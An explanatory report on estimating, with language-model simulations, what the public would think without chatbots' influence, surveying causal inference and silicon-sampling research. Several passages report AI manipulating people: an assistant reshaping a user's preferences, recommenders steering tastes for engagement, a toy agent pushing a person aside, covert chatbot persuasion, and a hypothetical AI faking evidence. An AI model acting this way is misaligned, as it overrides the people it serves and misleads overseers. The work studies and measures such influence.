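# Using language models to simulate what the public would think in a world without AI

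## What is public opinion in a world without AI, and why can it not simply be measured?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes survey the public to decide how those systems should behave. Many respondents now talk to chatbots regularly, so their answers may partly reflect what chatbots have told them, and a company that follows those answers may be following its own product's influence. One way to address this is to estimate what the public would think today if chatbots had never existed. Nobody can survey that public because it doesn't exist, so the proposal is to have language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, simulate its members.

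OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, carried out a survey of this kind in 2025 with about 1,000 people in 19 countries (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each person read at least five requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and changed some parts of the Model Spec. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues have since also collected the values behind people's preferences, in a form that others can inspect (*CoVal*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that the methods in its 2025 work do not capture how principles shift over time.

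Chatbots have had many opportunities to cause such shifts. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. In the United States, 49% of adults had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used one daily, according to Pew Research Center figures in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026).

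*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes an AI assistant that influences a user, Alice, until she eats unhealthily and feels no guilt about it. Alice now approves of the influence, though she might have found the outcome horrifying before it began. This is awkward for anyone who wants to build AI around what people want, because a developer who asks Alice today will conclude that the assistant is doing well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that we can't tell whether a system respects people's preferences or has shaped them just by checking that it satisfies the preferences they express.

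The earlier Alice is not necessarily right. People also learn true things from chatbots, so an opinion free of AI influence may be less informed. But a developer who wants to know how much of the public's approval comes from the systems themselves needs such an opinion for comparison.

### The baseline as a potential outcome

The *baseline without AI* is the set of opinions a population would hold now if a specified set of AI systems had not influenced it. Statisticians call a quantity like this a potential outcome. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the standard account, which Holland credits largely to Donald Rubin. Each person u has two possible responses. Y(u, t) is the person's response after some treatment t, and Y(u, c) is the response the same person would give at the same point in time under a control condition c. The effect of the treatment on that person is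 Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

Here the treatment is a world with the AI systems and the control is a world without them. Take one yes-or-no survey question, and count a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0. The average of Y(u, t) over the whole population is the observed level of support, O. The average of Y(u, c) is the baseline, B. The difference between them is the shift that AI has caused, s. So:

O = B + s

*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that "opinion" covers both the beliefs people hold and the answers they give to imperfect questionnaires. O and B both refer to answers. B is the percentage that the same questionnaire, given to the same population in the same way, would have produced in the world without the systems.

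An invented example shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a survey asks whether the government should guarantee every adult a basic income, meaning a regular payment with no conditions attached. In 2021, 48% say yes. In 2026, 57% say yes. Suppose also that, if the AI systems had never arrived, 52% would have said yes in 2026. Then O is 57, B is 52 and s is 5. Support rose by nine points in all:

57 − 48 = (52 − 48) + (57 − 52) = 4 + 5

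Without AI, support would still have risen from 48% to 52%, perhaps because rents went up or a popular politician took up the cause. AI accounts for the other five points of the rise to 57%. A researcher could measure the 48% and the 57% but not the 52%, and the estimate of AI's effect depends on that missing figure. If it were 60%, AI would have lowered support by three points, even though support rose by nine.

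The equation holds by definition, so it is easy to read too much into it. *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar split, between the natural evolution of opinion and the effect of an intervention, and warns that real opinion is neither one-dimensional nor linear. The shift s is a net figure, so five points could mean that AI led five people in every hundred to support the policy, or that it led fifteen to support it and ten to stop supporting it. If chatbots talked supporters out of the policy as often as they talked opponents into it, s would be zero even though many people had changed their minds. A value of s for one question also does not carry over to other questions, because an argument that moves many people on an unfamiliar policy may move hardly anyone on abortion.

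### Why no survey observes the baseline

A survey can record what a person says in the world that exists, but not what that person would have said in a world without AI. Because nobody can observe both responses in the same person, nobody can observe AI's effect on that person's response. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

Researchers often get around this problem, usually by comparing different people. About half of American adults have never used a chatbot, but their answers are a poor baseline because they differ from users in other ways. ABC News reports that Americans under 50 are more likely than older ones to use chatbots, and age is correlated with opinion on many subjects. Non-users have also avoided at most one part of AI's influence. They still read articles that journalists wrote with AI, argue with relatives who consulted a chatbot, and worry about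 the same headlines as everyone else.

Random assignment deals with the first difficulty, because it makes the two groups alike on average before the experiment starts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the kind of experiment that comes closest. It gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

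The quiet arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). On a yes-or-no version of the question, that was about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Much of the gap arose because 40% of the people in the quiet group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added prompts about economics to the platform.

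Other evidence is consistent with strong effects that people seldom encounter. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later among British adults. But Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported that only 8% of American adults were asking chatbots for information about the 2026 elections.

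None of these numbers is s. Velez and colleagues compared a chatbot instructed to persuade with one given no instructions. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the result doesn't show what effect the ordinary chatbot had on people's views compared with no chatbot. An experimenter could pay a random half of the participants to give up chatbots for a year, but that would measure the effect of personal use in a society that still had chatbots. To observe B, the experimenter would need a second copy of the whole society, without AI. Another country with fewer chatbots is a poor substitute, because it would also differ in its politics, its economy and much else.

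### Why an old survey is not the baseline

A survey from 2021 cannot measure B, even though ChatGPT had not influenced its respondents. B is what people would think *now* in a world without AI, and opinion would have changed since 2021 anyway.

The old survey would be good enough if the response under the control condition did not depend on when one measures it, an assumption Holland calls temporal stability. This is reasonable for a lamp, which would still be off now if it was off a minute ago and nobody had touched the switch. For public opinion, it is sometimes roughly true and sometimes badly wrong. People mostly keep their views, according to the research that *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) draws on, but attitudes to same-sex marriage changed dramatically.

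Opinion can also change a lot in two years. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. ABC News suggests that the change from a Democratic to a Republican president may explain this, which seems likely. If so, the shift had little to do with what chatbots told people.

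In the basic income example, using the 2021 figure as the baseline would put AI's effect at nine points when the true figure is five. Extending the trend from earlier surveys would probably give a closer estimate, but it assumes that nothing except AI would have changed the trend after 2021, and there were elections, wars and inflation in those years. The population has also changed, because some of the people who answered in 2021 have died and people who were 14 then are now adults.

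### Which AI, and from what date

There is no single baseline, because B depends on which AI systems are removed and from what date. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are AI too, and they were in use long before ChatGPT. Removing them as well would mean imagining a public that had read different news for a decade or more. Removing only what chatbots say to their users, while keeping the news about AI and the fear of losing work to it, would be a much smaller change. The choice matters for a question like basic income, which some people may favour because a chatbot argued for it and others because they expect AI to take their jobs. The baseline used from here on is *no generative chatbots after November 2022*, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It keeps search engines and social media algorithms but removes generative chatbots, which compose their own replies, and everything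 that followed from them, including the text people wrote with them and the public argument about them.

### What a language model is

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the word "Paris" gets a high probability. To write a paragraph, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

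The model learns to make these predictions from text, not from rules written by hand. It is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength called a weight. Developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, much of it from the internet. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to improve it. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

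Pre-training produces a *base model*, which only continues text. Given the words "Asked about a basic income, the retired teacher said that", it writes a continuation that resembles similar passages in its training text. It might have the teacher support the idea on one run and reject it on the next.

*Post-training* is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good replies, reward outputs that people rate highly and penalise ones that people rate badly. This changes the content of the model's answers as well as their style. For example, an assistant may answer a question about basic income with a balanced summary where the base model would have taken a side.

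A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its developers included no text. A model with a 2021 cutoff has no information about ChatGPT, while one with a 2025 cutoff has processed much text about chbots and much written by them. The cutoff is less exact than it sounds, because developers often update a model with further training or connect it to databases of recent facts. Researchers who want a firm boundary can train a new model only on old text.

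### Why simulation appeals

Language models can produce answers where no survey has any. *AI-Augmented Surveys* trained models on nationally representative surveys and had them predict missing answers. On questions entirely new to the model, the best one scored 0.701 at predicting individual people's opinions. This score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen person who agreed as more likely to agree than a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The models also filled in years with no answers, estimating, for instance, that opposition to busing (sending children to schools in other districts to reduce racial segregation) would have stayed broadly stable after the early 1990s.

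A surveyor could in principle have asked those questions at the time, but nobody could have surveyed people in a 2026 without chatbots. Simulation seems to offer a way to study that world, because a researcher can describe a respondent and their world to a language model and ask it the survey questions. Repeating this for many invented respondents gives a silicon sample, a set of survey answers from a language model. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a blog post for a graduate seminar on forecasting, describes the attraction for social scientists: "They can create whichever publics they imagine."

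Simulation is attractive for estimating the baseline because a researcher can ask one simulated person the basic income question twice, once in a world with chatbots and once in a world without them, and record both answers. A real person can be observed in only one of those worlds, which is Holland's Fundamental Problem. The second answer is useful only if the simulated person responds as the real one would have, and Recht has "no idea" why anyone thinks these simulations are more than a chatbot illusion.

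## Who has proposed simulating people to find values that AI has not influenced?

Several groups have proposed similar simulations, but none of the proposals described here estimates what a whole society would value today without AI. Work on recommender systems (programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees next) comes nearest to measuring AI's influence, by simulating how users' preferences would develop if a particular system were not steering them. Hubinger and co-authors suggested asking a language model what people would write in a world without advanced AI, but they wanted it to produce research rather than opinion polls. Other researchers simulate past societies, public deliberation or panels of voters to supply AI with values, but do not remove AI's influence on present-day opinion.

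### Preferences without the recommender

If fans of one kind of video are easier to keep watching, a recommender trained to maximise long-term viewing can do better by moving everyone's taste towards that kind. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies check whether a new recommender would change users' preferences before they release it, by simulating its effect on their existing users.

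The method starts from records of which items an earlier recommender offered each user and which ones the user picked. The records do not contain preferences, so a neural network infers them, predicting at each point in a user's history what the user will prefer next. The researchers supply a fixed rule that turns those preferences into a probability of picking each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the real ones.

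The trained network can then simulate a user. The researchers give it a real person's history, offer it a list of items from the new recommender, let it pick one, add the pick to the history and repeat. They run this many times to forecast how that person's preferences would drift, then add up the forecasts to get the drift for all users.

To isolate the recommender's own effect, the researchers run the simulation again with a recommender that offers items at random. They call the resulting drift the *natural preference shift*. Ideally they would have simulated a user who could look through all the content and choose freely, but no data exist on such people.

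The comparison needs a measure of distance. Let u stand for a user's preferences at time t under the new recommender, n for the preferences the same user would have had with random items, and x for the item the user picks under the new recommender. All three are lists of numbers, and u · x (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results) is the value the user gets from the item. Then:

D = Σ E[u · x − n · x]

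Here E is the average over simulated runs and Σ sums over the time steps. D is large when users value what the recommender gives them but would not have valued it otherwise. For example, D is high if a recommender turns a keen gardener into a follower of celebrity gossip, because the gardener would otherwise have had little interest in the gossip. D plays much the same role as s, the shift caused by AI, except that it compares one recommender with random recommendations.

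A developer can use D as a warning, and Carroll and colleagues say that large departures from natural drift should prompt more investigation. A developer can also build D into training, where the penalised recommender earns credit for items that users value under their final, natural and starting preferences. Using the starting preferences is like using an old survey as the baseline, and the researchers call it "very crude".

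They tested this on simulated users, in an environment where a recommender could increase engagement by changing users' preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drew users' preferences into one narrow region. The items it recommended were worth 7.49 to users by their final preferences but −1.09 by their natural preferences, so D was 8.58. With the penalty, the two values were 5.28 and 4.57, and D fell to 0.71. The penalty removed most of the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. A recommender trained only to win the user's next choice, with no penalty, also shifted preferences, with a D of 3.70, so a system can change what people want even if its training gives it no reason to plan ahead.

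Those figures come from calculations with full access to how the simulated users worked, which nobody has for real people. When the researchers used the trained network instead, it ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the shift. For an unpenalised recommender trained inside the simulation, the network's estimates give a D of 5.01, while the true value was 8.23. This error is a concern for measuring AI's influence this way because it made the influence look smaller than it was.

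The method also leaves out much of what would have to change in a world without AI. It simulates each user's preferences changing in isolation, without friends or newspapers that the recommender has also influenced. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world too, and a model might need far more data to learn this dependence.

### Taking away the incentive to influence people

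A simulated alternative can also change what a system learns to do. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Farquhar and colleagues propose a training objective that gives no credit for results achieved through the delicate part, so that developers do not have to write down which beliefs are good.

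They illustrate this with a simulated agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river. Under the new objective, training calculates rewards as if the person had stayed on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it did not set out to cause.

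The agent chooses the action a that maximises U(a, Z₀), where U is the total reward and Z₀ is how the delicate part of the world would have developed if the agent had taken some default action. For a recommender or a chatbot, Z₀ would be what users would have preferred under the default action. Z₀ is a potential outcome, like the baseline B, and nobody can observe it.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to model how people's preferences would develop without the AI's influence. They consider it most principled to simulate that development under a default policy that the designers trust. A less demanding way is to apply a rule for how preferences usually change, and the simplest is to keep preferences fixed at their starting values. In a simulated recommender with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article, all three slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

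None of them stopped the drift, because the simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some. The method removes the incentive to influence people, but a system can still influence them as a side effect. For example, a chatbot trained this way could still shift opinion on basic income if millions of people asked about it and received similar answers. The method is therefore a way to build a less manipulative system, but it would not measure how much the system had shifted opinion.

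### Asking for text from a world without AI

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, come closest to describing the request needed to estimate B. They treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, given the text in the prompt. They suggest having the model predict what humans would produce in a world without AIs. They wanted to get difficult work, such as AI safety research, from powerful models without relying on the output of an AI that might have harmful goals.

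The model may predict an AI author anyway. The researchers had a version of GPT-3.5 write a short article about the future of AI and then complete the sentence "This article was written by". It answered "an AI writer", though they caution that post-training may have encouraged this. The general problem should still grow as AI produces more of the text online. It also depends on the quality of the text requested. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from two exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022.

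Researchers also cannot establish that AI does not exist by stating it in the prompt, because a prompt is just more text, which could be false. They can only supply evidence, such as news reports of a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories or of a long collapse in AI research. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work.

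Evidence of this kind can backfire if it is too unlikely. Suppose the model assigns probability p to the existence of a powerful AI that could and would fake the reports, and suppose that, if there is no such AI, the reports would appear with probability q. Given the reports, the probability that an AI faked them is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With invented numbers, if p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 10,000, the result is about 91%, so reports meant to rule out AI have made it the most likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because they want to ask for things like a full solution to AI alignment, which would be astonishing if it appeared next year.

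Faked evidence is a smaller concern when simulating public opinion, because answers to survey questions are not astonishing. The proposed evidence itself is a bigger concern, because a nuclear war would set AI back but also change what people think about taxes, government and foreigners. Those changes hardly matter to someone who wants a research paper, but they would ruin an estimate of B, which is meant to isolate the effect of chatbots.

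Hubinger and colleagues also consider removing AI-written text from the training data, but object that a superintelligent AI could manipulate people into writing text that serves its goals. Ordinary chatbots create a milder version of this problem without trying to manipulate anyone. If someone picks up an argument for basic income from a chatbot and repeats it in their own words, a filter for AI-written text will not remove it because a human wrote it.

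### Models of past centuries

Training only on text from the past avoids that problem. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used historical text to build models of earlier societies in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI trained on today's values would reinforce them, including any moral mistakes. For instance, if people in the 1700s had consulted chatbots trained on the opinions of their time, the chatbots might have helped keep slavery respectable. Qiu and colleagues want AI to learn how moral views have changed, so that it does not hold back further change.

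They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and sorted it by century. They then trained two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's language model, further on each century's text, which produced 18 models covering nine centuries. Each model represents the people of its time. To compare the models, the researchers asked each one thousands of moral questions and summarized its answers in 19 numbers, which describe, for example, how the model chooses between conflicting moral rules.

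PG-Coevolve, one of the tests by Qiu and colleagues, simulates people and an AI influencing each other. The AI learns from the preferences of a model that represents people in one century. That model then trains on the AI's output while also moving towards the values of the next century, and the process repeats. The researchers compare the result with models trained only on historical text, which represent how values developed without AI. The score is higher when the simulated people come to resemble people of later centuries, so it measures whether the AI helps or hinders movement in the direction that history took. No method of training the AI was best throughout these runs, and the researchers call their results exploratory.

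The test has a path without AI to compare against because almost all of that history took place without AI. That path is missing for the years since 2022, and a method that moves a century at a time could not fill a four-year gap.

ProgressGym's historical models began as Llama 3, which had already learned from a great deal of modern text. Qiu and colleagues found that the models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Almost all the documents are in English. ProgressGym offers a useful design for comparing a society with AI to one without it, but its simulated people are too rough to provide the baseline.

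### Simulated citizens as a source of values

In the essay *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, suggested using language models to simulate public deliberation on questions of value. Leike presented this as a personal idea, not OpenAI's plan. The essay pointed out that AI systems already have to deal with such questions. A chatbot has to respond somehow when a user asks about abortion or wants a racist joke, and later systems may help to decide which research to pursue or which drugs to approve.

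The essay's subtitle describes it as a step towards *coherent extrapolated volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. B is a different hypothetical, because it keeps whatever ignorance and prejudice people would have had without chatbots. Deliberation is supposed to improve people's existing views, but it does not undo the influences that produced them. If the members of a simulated assembly resemble people who have used chatbots for three years, they will bring what they learned from chatbots into the discussion.

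Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went further and trained a model on the choices of a simulated citizen assembly. A real citizen assembly brings together a representative group of people, chosen by lot, to discuss a public question. In the simulated version, each question offers two outcomes, such as a national carbon tax in the United States and a 10% fall in global poverty. For each question, the researchers drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and gave each one a political party at random. A language model, Llama 3.3, then played each citizen and cast a vote. The assembly's estimated preference for the first outcome over the second is the share of citizens who voted for it:

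p = (votes for the first outcome) / K

K is the number of citizens, so if four of six choose the fall in poverty, its share is 4/6, or 67%. The researchers trained a smaller model until its probability of choosing each outcome was close to these shares. On 2,550 questions held out of training, the smaller model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% after. It also showed less political bias.

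The 90.6% measures agreement with simulated citizens and does not show whether real Americans would have voted the same way. The citizens vote without talking to one another, so the assembly is a very small opinion poll. When opinion is evenly split, the typical sampling error with six voters is about 20 percentage points. Training on thousands of questions can average out some of this error, but six votes on basic income are too few to detect a shift of five points. The results also depend on how the researchers see the parties, because the prompt warns against giving Democrats far-left views or Republicans moderate ones.

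Nothing in this procedure removes AI's influence. The profiles describe Americans in 2023, the prompt does not ask for a world without chatbots, and the model that simulates the citizens was post-trained as an assistant. Mazeika and colleagues were trying to replace values they found troubling in existing models, which did not require knowing what the public would have thought without AI. Their work does show that a developer could easily turn an estimate of B into training data if one were available.

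### A training target, a measure or an alarm

A developer with an estimate of B could train a model to match it, report it as a measure of AI's influence, or use it as a warning that people should investigate. These uses require different degrees of accuracy. In the invented example about basic income, 57% of the public supports the policy and 52% would have supported it without chatbots. Suppose a simulation wrongly estimates the baseline at 60% instead of 52%.

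If the developer trains the chatbot to match the mistaken 60% figure, the chatbot learns to reflect a public more favourable to basic income than either the real public or the one without AI, and may then push real opinion further in that direction. Carroll et al. and Farquhar et al. also use simulated preferences in training, but more cautiously. They use them to discourage a system from changing people's preferences, not to train it to promote the simulated ones.

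If the developer used the simulation to measure AI's influence, the same mistake would lead it to announce that AI had lowered support when AI had raised it. A useful measure has to be accurate to within a few points on a question like this one. How closely simulated people match real ones is a large subject in itself.

A simulation can tolerate more error as an alarm than as a measure, because an alarm only has to pick out the questions on which AI may have changed opinion a lot. The network that Carroll and colleagues trained understated the shifts but ranked the recommenders correctly, so it would have been a poor measure but a fairly good alarm. A false alarm would lead to an unnecessary survey. Missing a real change is more serious, because a developer could cite the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing had changed.

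A simulation that warns of possible AI influence is more useful if it also suggests what investigators could ask. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, argue that simulated respondents should answer in their own words, because fixed options hide people's reasons and any views the researcher did not anticipate. Only 11 of the 53 simulation studies they reviewed included any free text. They also suggest using simulations to try out questions before surveying real people. Suppose a simulated public without chatbots often objects to the cost of basic income, while real respondents seldom mention it. Interviewers could then ask real people whether they had weighed the cost and decided it was worth paying, or had never come across the objection.

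### Can a simulated citizen consent?

Predicting that someone would agree is different from getting their agreement. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) warns against using language models to automate parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, or in ways that threaten to replace fair and open procedures for settling conflicts of interest. Even if a simulation could predict every vote in a referendum, cancelling the referendum would deprive people of the chance to argue, change their minds and take part in the decision.

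This objection is especially strong when the simulated public is one without AI. A developer who trained a chatbot on the 52% would be following a guess about the opinions of people who do not exist. The developer would also be setting aside the views of actual people because a chatbot might have influenced them, even though some of them had changed their minds for good reasons.

Using the estimate as an alarm avoids most of this, because the simulation then decides nothing. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* similarly argues that language models should stay well clear of formal democratic decisions but can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information and form political groups. An estimate that chatbots had raised support for basic income by five points could contribute to that kind of debate. People who heard about it might go back to the arguments and change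 their minds again, or conclude that the chatbots had been right.

Whoever runs the alarm still has some power, because they choose which questions to simulate and how large a shift warrants investigation. If the chatbot's maker runs it, the company has an interest in both choices. It could publicly commit to the questions and the threshold before running the simulation, so that outsiders could see whether it had ignored a result.

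## How does a language model produce a simulated opinion poll?

Argyle, Busby and colleagues worked out the standard method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They gave short autobiographies of real Americans to GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, and recorded how the model continued each one. Researchers have since varied almost every part of the procedure, most often what they tell the model about each person.

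### From a backstory to an answer

Argyle and colleagues took their respondents from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. They turned each person's answers into a *backstory*, a few sentences written in the first person. To simulate voting, they used up to ten facts: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the flag, and state. If someone had skipped a question, they left out the sentence based on it.

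Researchers follow the backstory with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for". The next word is likely to be a candidate's name, and the backstory affects which name is more likely.

Several words can stand for the same candidate, so the researchers added up their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.30, "Donald" 0.12, "Clinton" 0.20 and "Hillary" 0.08. That makes 0.42 for Trump and 0.28 for Clinton. The other 0.30 belongs to words that name neither, and the method ignores them. This simulated person's probability of voting for Trump is then:

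0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 60%

This works when the answer is a word or two. For longer answers, the researchers had the model write text, picking each word at random but favouring likelier words. In one study, GPT-3 listed four words that describe Republicans or Democrats. In another, GPT-3 was given a mock interview with a real person's answers to eleven questions, and it answered a twelfth. The same backstory can produce different answers on different runs, just as two people with the same background can disagree.

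The surveys dated from 2012, 2016 and 2020, and GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The first silicon samples therefore simulated people without chatbots, though not people in 2026. To estimate the baseline B this way, a researcher would need backstories for the 2026 population as it would have been without chatbots, and a model with information about everything that has happened since 2019 except chatbots and their effects.

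### Weighting the answers

People who write a lot online are not typical of the public, so a model with no backstory may reproduce the opinions of the wrong mix of people. Argyle and colleagues corrected for this by taking their backstories from a nationally representative survey. The population estimate is:

P(answer) = Σ P(group) × P(answer | group)

P(group) is the group's share of the population, P(answer | group) is the probability that a member of the group gives the answer, and Σ means the sum over all groups. The shares come from a survey or census, and the model supplies the probabilities. If every backstory describes a different person, each person counts as a group and the estimate is an average over people.

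Here are invented figures for the basic income question:

| Age group | Share of population | Support with chatbots | Support without chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 30% | 70% | 62% |
| 35–64 | 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 40% | 37% |

With chatbots: (0.30 × 0.70) + (0.50 × 0.56) + (0.20 × 0.40) = 57%

Without chatbots: (0.30 × 0.62) + (0.50 × 0.52) + (0.20 × 0.37) = 52%

These match the 57% and 52% in the earlier example. If the researcher had skipped the weighting and 60% of the simulated people were young, 35% middle-aged and 5% old, the first estimate would have been about 64% instead of 57%. That error is larger than the five-point shift the researcher is looking for. Weighting corrects only the age groups' shares, so if the model is wrong about what older people think, the estimate will still be wrong.

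The share of people in each group might differ in a world without chatbots. The number who call themselves liberal might change, for example, though the number over 65 would be much the same. Suppose a chatbot made a woman more liberal, and she came to favour basic income as a result. A backstory that describes her as liberal contains the chatbot's influence, and telling the model that she has never used a chatbot would not remove it. A researcher could use only facts that chatbots cannot have changed, such as age, or facts that a survey recorded before November 2022. But party and ideology, which chatbots might have changed, are very useful for predicting political opinions, and GPT-3 could predict votes from either.

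### Four criteria for a faithful sample

Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging whether a model is faithful enough to use in research:

1. Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
2. Readers can work out important parts of the backstory from the answers.
3. The answers follow naturally from the backstory and the question, in form and tone as well as content.
4. The answers show the same relationships between ideas, backgrounds and behaviour as real data. For example, if churchgoers are more likely than other people to oppose a policy, simulated churchgoers should be too.

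They tested the first two by showing the four-word lists to 2,873 people. These readers thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance.

The researchers set no pass mark but ask for repeated support across different data and groups. A more serious problem for estimating B is that a sample could meet all four criteria and still get the overall percentage wrong. If every simulated group were five points too favourable to basic income, the answers would still read naturally and the differences between groups would be the same. An error of that size could hide the whole effect of AI in the example. The first and fourth criteria also require comparison with human answers, which don't exist for a world without chatbots.

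### Random personas

The original method needs a record of each respondent. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) needed only the percentages for a whole group. They created each simulated person by drawing eight characteristics, such as race and party, separately from their overall distributions in the 2020 ANES. They then gave each person's description to GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, with a survey question. The simulated vote shares for the 2020 election came close to the real ones.

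Drawing each simulated person's characteristics separately ignores the correlations between them. If 40% of a population is Republican and 30% is liberal, about 12% of the simulated people will be liberal Republicans (0.40 × 0.30), though such people are much rarer in reality. Errors like this may cancel out in a national total, but they make it hard to study how different kinds of people would have responded to a world without AI.

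An advantage of this method for estimating B is that it doesn't require records of individuals from a world that never existed. A researcher could take ages from a current census. Current percentages for party and ideology would come from people who already live with chatbots, so the researcher could extend earlier trends instead. The percentages Sun and colleagues used came from people surveyed before ChatGPT.

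### Digital twins

A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent built from one real person's answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that every twin is incomplete, because no set of answers fully captures a person.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans to create digital twins of them. Each person answered about 500 questions over four sessions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and economic games. Each twin is essentially a very long prompt that lists every question, the available options and the person's choice. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) illustrates this format, and *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) compares the raw record with written profiles of the same person.

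*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) also uses interviews. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and views on social issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The researchers gave a model a person's transcript, survey answers or both, along with up to four new questions, and told it to imitate the person. The prompt excluded the answers they were testing the model on. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its simulations predict people's survey answers better than simulations based on demographics alone.

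Park and colleagues identified two ways a model gets survey answers from an interview. Sometimes the person has already given the answer while talking about something else, and sometimes the model has to infer it. For example, it can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The people interviewed had stated the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and said enough for the model to infer the answers to about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relies on what it has learned about similar people.

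Chatbots were already available when all these participants gave their answers. Park and colleagues held their interviews in the summer of 2024, and Toubia and colleagues ran their survey between January and March 2025. If a participant repeated a chatbot's argument for basic income, the model would treat it as the person's own view, and deleting every mention of AI from the transcript would not remove the argument. The participant might not be able to identify it as a chatbot's, because people often forget where they first heard something.

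Older records would avoid this problem. *Synthetic Personalities* builds twins from existing panels, which are surveys that question the same people repeatedly over the years. If a panel began early enough, a researcher could use only the answers from before November 2022. The twin would represent the person as of 2022, so the researcher would still have to account for the next four years. Adding the person's real experiences from those years could reintroduce AI's influence, because the person may have lost a job to AI or married someone they met through work at an AI company.

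### Models trained on past surveys

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee train a prediction system on the General Social Survey (GSS), which has tracked American opinion since 1972, instead of having a model play a person. Their data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions from 33 rounds of the survey, the last in 2021. Most people answered only a small share of the questions, so most cells in the grid of people and questions are empty.

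The system fills an empty cell by combining three lists of 50 numbers, which represent the question, the person and the year. A language model processes the wording of the question, and a small trainable layer turns its output into the first list, so questions with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The numbers for people and years start out random. Training adjusts them until the predictions fit the known answers, so people with similar patterns of belief get similar numbers. Another network multiplies and combines the three lists, so the effect of one can depend on another. For instance, a pandemic may change liberals' and conservatives' views on vaccine mandates differently. The output is the probability that the person agrees, and a weighted average of these probabilities across people gives the population estimate.

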